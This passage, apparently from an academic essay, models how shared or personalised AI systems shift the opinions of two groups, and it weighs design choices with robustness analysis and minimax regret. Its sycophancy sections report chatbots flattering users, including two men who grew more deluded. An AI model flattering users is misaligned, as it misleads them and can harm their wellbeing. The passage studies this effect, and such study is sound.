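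The communities should have camps of unequal size. Plain averaging and fixed anchors then predict no difference between communities with frozen AIs and those with retrained AIs, as long as everyone relies on the AI equally. Under bounded confidence, retraining can close a gap that a frozen AI would leave open, as in the earlier example with a 70 to 30 split. A difference would therefore suggest that influence depends on how far apart beliefs are, unless one camp relies on the AI more than the other. The scheduled conversations would show whether one does.

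This comparison needs many communities, because everyone in a community shares the same AI. A study with 3,000 people in 30 communities has only 30 independent cases for measuring the effect of retraining.

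## Using the results in decisions about AI

Developers have to decide how often to retrain an AI and how far to adapt it to each user, although nobody knows which updating rule their users follow. They can look for choices that work well under every rule, but philosophers of science have long disputed whether agreement between simplified models is evidence about the real world.

### Agreement between models

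The argument in favour comes from population biology, where every manageable model contains assumptions that biologists know to be false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share one central assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably come from the shared assumption rather than the simplifications.

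*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates this with a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of predators to prey averages $rb/m$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls, leaving more prey per predator. This result still holds if the model limits how many prey the environment can support or how much each predator can eat. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but this no longer follows once the model limits how many prey the environment can support.

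In Weisberg's statement of the surviving result, the pesticide favours the prey if a system has the structure that the models share, other things being equal. Similarly, the camps merge under an updating rule if everyone keeps moving towards the same constant answer, in steps that do not shrink too fast, and nothing pulls them back. Plain averaging, naive Bayesian updating and a confidence bound of 0.35 all meet this condition in the two-camp example, but only experiments can establish whether people meet it.

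Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, object that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. If all are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, and they regard it as a method of discovery.

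Models of the human-AI loop share at least one doubtful assumption, that everyone hears the AI's view on the topic in every round. In the basic income experiment described earlier, many people never heard it. If users discuss a topic with the AI in only one round in ten, plain averaging leaves a gap of nearly 0.5 after ten rounds instead of 0.064. Trying more updating rules would not reveal this error, because the models would all still make the same assumption.

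Levins replied that observation still enters the process, first in choosing the shared assumption and later in testing the predictions. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen answers a 2025 argument by McLoone, Orzack and Sober that modellers learn nothing from agreement between models, because what a model implies is a matter of logic. Lehtinen points out that modellers do not know all the implications in advance, so finding that a result survives without some assumption gives them reason to be more confident that the remaining assumptions produce it. He accepts that this confirmation is not empirical, and that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

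A simple model can show that an outcome is possible. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes a logical possibility from a causal one, for which the modeller can state the conditions. The claim that retraining could merge two camps describes only a logical possibility. Specifying that retraining merges a 70 to 30 split if people ignore answers more than 0.25 away from their own view brings the claim much closer to a causal possibility and identifies what to measure. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018) is more critical and argues that calling a result merely possible does not make the model more valuable. This seems right for developers, who already know that many things are possible and need to know which conditions hold.

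### The Zollman effect

Philosophers have already seen what can happen when a simple model of communication suggests practical advice. In 2007, Kevin Zollman simulated researchers who choose between two options, such as an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know how well the old drug works but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each round has three steps:

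1. Each researcher uses the drug that they currently think is better on, for example, 1,000 patients.
2. They share the results with their contacts.
3. Everyone updates by Bayes' theorem.

If everyone gives up on the new drug, nobody collects more data on it and the mistake becomes permanent. This can happen when all the researchers see an unlucky batch of results at once. Zollman found that researchers who communicated with fewer colleagues took longer to agree but were more likely to choose the better drug. He concluded that more isolated researchers are preferable when accuracy matters most, and other philosophers repeated the idea.

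Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with a much wider range of parameters. They compared a network in which everyone communicates with a ring in which each researcher has two contacts. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better drug in 100% of runs and the fully connected network in 99.12%. However, the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected network took 20.

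The effect is therefore noticeable only when there are few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the options. Zollman wrote that the ranking of the networks stayed the same for all parameter settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but they found no difference between the networks over much of the parameter range.

In the abstract of a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues said that only robust results should generate advice for the real world, and called less communication among researchers "a robustly poor recommendation". The published article says more cautiously that confidence in the effect should fall "to some degree", because nobody knows which parameter values describe real research communities. It also suggests better remedies that don't require researchers to hide results from each other. They could keep testing an option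 that looks unpromising, or require more data before rejecting it.

Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed the model's assumptions as well as its parameters. When scientists were cautious about abandoning their current theory, the ring lost its advantage even for difficult questions. Letting them criticise each other's work did not by itself remove that advantage. Experiments with people also gave mixed results. According to Šešelja, two found that less connected groups solved problems better, while a third, in which participants could keep searching individually, found that well-connected groups did better.

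Zollman's researchers benefited because some of them kept testing the new drug, and isolation was only one way to achieve this. Similarly, a developer may be able to preserve independent evidence without giving users separate AIs.

### Four choices tested against the rules

The table applies four design choices to the two-camp example. Its numbers are the long-run gaps between the camps, which start 0.6 apart. For slower retraining, the camps are split 70 to 30, because with equal camps the AI answers 0.5 however often the developer retrains it. The personal AI repeats each user's opinion. "Less sycophancy" means replacing an AI that answers halfway between the mean and the user's opinion with one that answers the mean.

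| Rule | Slower retraining | Personal AI instead of a shared one | Less sycophancy | Telling users the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No effect | 0.6 instead of 0 | 0 either way, but sooner | No effect |
| Fixed anchor | No effect | 0.6 instead of 0.48 | 0.48 instead of 0.53 | No effect |
| Naive Bayesian | No effect | 0.6 instead of 0 | 0 either way, but sooner | 0.48 instead of 0 |
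| Bounded confidence, bound 0.25 | Camps merge later | 0.6 either way | 0.6 instead of 0 | No effect |
| Discounting, half the usual weight | No effect | 0.6 instead of 0 | 0 either way, but sooner | May reduce the weight further |
| Biased assimilation, $b=0.5$ | Slower drift to an extreme | 1 instead of 0 | 0 either way, but sooner | No effect |
| Repulsion beyond 0.25 | Camps merge later | 0.6 instead of 1 | 1 instead of 0 | May make the AI a rival |

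No choice moves the gap in the same direction under every rule. Whether a wider gap helps or harms depends on what the developer wants.

#### Slower retraining

If the AI keeps 90% of its old answer at each retraining, the smaller camp starts to listen in round 27 instead of round 10 under bounded confidence. Under repulsion, the AI starts to attract the smaller camp after 42 rounds instead of 14, a delay of seven years if the developer retrains four times a year. These delays help a developer who wants to preserve disagreement and hinder one who wants the camps to understand each other.

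Under mild biased assimilation, where people end up also depends on whether the AI is retrained. An AI frozen at its first answer of 0.38 brings everyone to about 0.27. If the AI is retrained, its answer falls along with their beliefs, and everyone eventually reaches 0. Slower retraining gives a developer more time to notice the drift.

For naive Bayesians who double-count their own beliefs, slower retraining delays lock-in but doesn't prevent it, because each retraining still returns more certainty than people put in. The belief that gets locked in is at least based on more observations.

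The best theoretical case for slower retraining comes from Acemoglu and colleagues, who found a speed threshold that concerns accuracy under plain averaging. Their AI starts from an average of people's original beliefs, so its first answer adds no error of its own. But if the first version is biased, slower retraining gives that bias more weight in the final consensus.

#### Personal and local AI

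A personal AI preserves the spread of opinion under plain averaging and prevents polarization under repulsion. Under biased assimilation, it causes polarization that a shared AI would have avoided. Under bounded confidence, it makes no difference when the two camps are equal in size. When they are split 70 to 30, a personal AI leaves the gap between them at 0.6, while a retrained shared AI would eventually have brought them together.

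Giving each camp its own AI would preserve fewer distinct opinions than giving each person one. Suppose the lower camp is divided between 0.1 and 0.3, and the upper camp between 0.7 and 0.9. Under plain averaging, personal AIs preserve all four opinions, one AI per camp leaves two, and a shared AI leaves one. With one AI per camp, the variance falls only from 0.10 to 0.09, so a developer who tracked only variance would hardly notice that the number of distinct opinions had halved. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the local AIs that improve learning specialise by topic, so the result does not support giving each political camp its own AI.

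#### Less sycophancy

Reducing sycophancy can have opposite effects depending on how sycophantic the AI already is. Under bounded confidence, as in the earlier example of a partly adapted AI, answers that lean towards users' opinions can influence people who would ignore the mean opinion. Removing some sycophancy from an AI that only repeats its users' opinions therefore brings the camps together, but removing all of it can leave them apart again. With a bound of 0.25, people listen at first only if the AI moves at least a sixth of the way from the mean towards their opinion.

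The case for reducing sycophancy is stronger when chatbots supply facts instead of positions. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, any reduction lowers the risk of false certainty for naive users. Informed users are a partial exception because they stop learning from a very sycophantic chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models in 2025 were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. Lowering the rate from 70% to 40% could slightly raise the risk for informed users, but their risk would still be far below that of naive users. This exception disappears if the chatbot can report only true facts.

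#### Telling users where answers come from

Telling users about the source of an AI's answers has no effect on those who give the AI a fixed weight. It helps naive Bayesians who learn from it to stop counting repeated answers as new evidence. It can also make users rely on the AI too much if they wrongly conclude that an answer pools many independent estimates. If opinion is split 70 to 30, telling the smaller camp that most of the training text came from the other side might lead its members to discount the AI's answers or move away from them.

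Real users may not respond as informed Bayesians do. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who became more deluded even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. They also cite studies in which some people became more sceptical after noticing sycophancy, while others accepted or liked it. A developer should therefore test a notice about sycophancy on users before relying on it.

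### Choosing without a best model

A developer can compare options without deciding which updating rule is right. With the strictest method, the developer accepts an option only if it beats the alternative under every model. Acemoglu and colleagues apply this standard to networks and patterns of AI use. A developer who applied it to updating rules would often reject every option.

Minimax regret is less strict. An option's regret under a given rule is how much worse it does than the best option under that rule. The developer finds each option's largest regret across the rules and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

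Suppose the developer wants a small long-run gap and can choose among a shared AI, a personal AI that repeats each user's opinion, and a half-adapted AI that answers halfway between the first two. Each entry gives the gap, with the regret in brackets.

| Rule | Shared AI | Half-adapted AI | Personal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| Fixed anchor | 0.48 (0) | 0.53 (0.05) | 0.6 (0.12) |
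| Bounded confidence, bound 0.25 | 0.6 (0.6) | 0 (0) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| Repulsion beyond 0.25 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| Biased assimilation, $b=2$ | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Largest gap (largest regret) | 1 (1) | 1 (0.05) | 1 (0.6) |

Looking only at the largest gap would not help a developer choose between options, since strong biased assimilation drives the camps to the extremes whatever the developer does. Regret excludes harm that no option could prevent, so it favours the half-adapted AI. However, this AI would fail the strictest test, because it does slightly worse than a shared AI if people have fixed anchors.

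Minimax regret has two weaknesses. It gives an implausible rule as much influence as a likely one, and its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Without the half-adapted AI, the largest regret would be 0.4 for the shared AI and 0.6 for the personal one, so the developer would prefer the shared AI. Adding the half-adapted AI raises the shared AI's largest regret to 1, which ranks it below the personal AI.

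A developer who is willing to assign probabilities to the rules can use the average gap as a check. Even if nobody is ever repelled, the half-adapted AI has a smaller average gap than the shared one unless fixed anchors are more than 11 times as likely as a bound of 0.25. The choice between these two AIs therefore depends mainly on whether people still listen to an answer 0.3 away from their own view. The developer could measure this before launch, and sensitivity indices can identify similar factors in a larger model.

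### Deciding what counts as a good outcome

All of these regrets depend on the assumption that a smaller gap is better, which may be reasonable for a question of fact where the truth lies near 0.5. If the camps disagree about values, the developer may instead want the AI to leave their disagreement as it was. The predictions stay the same, but the loss becomes the distance between the final gap and the initial gap of 0.6. The recommendation then reverses, because the personal AI does at least as well as the other two under all five rules.

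Whether to preserve diversity is therefore a value judgement for the developer, the users or a regulator. A model can predict how much of the spread in opinions will survive, but not whether the surviving opinions are worth having. For example, if the truth is 0.8, a shared AI that brings everyone to 0.5 makes one camp's beliefs more accurate and the other's less accurate by the same amount.

Choosing training data involves a similar judgement. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that training weights redistribute influence between groups even when nobody intends to discriminate. A developer who gives more weight to a minority has decided whose beliefs count for more, whether or not the consensus becomes more accurate.
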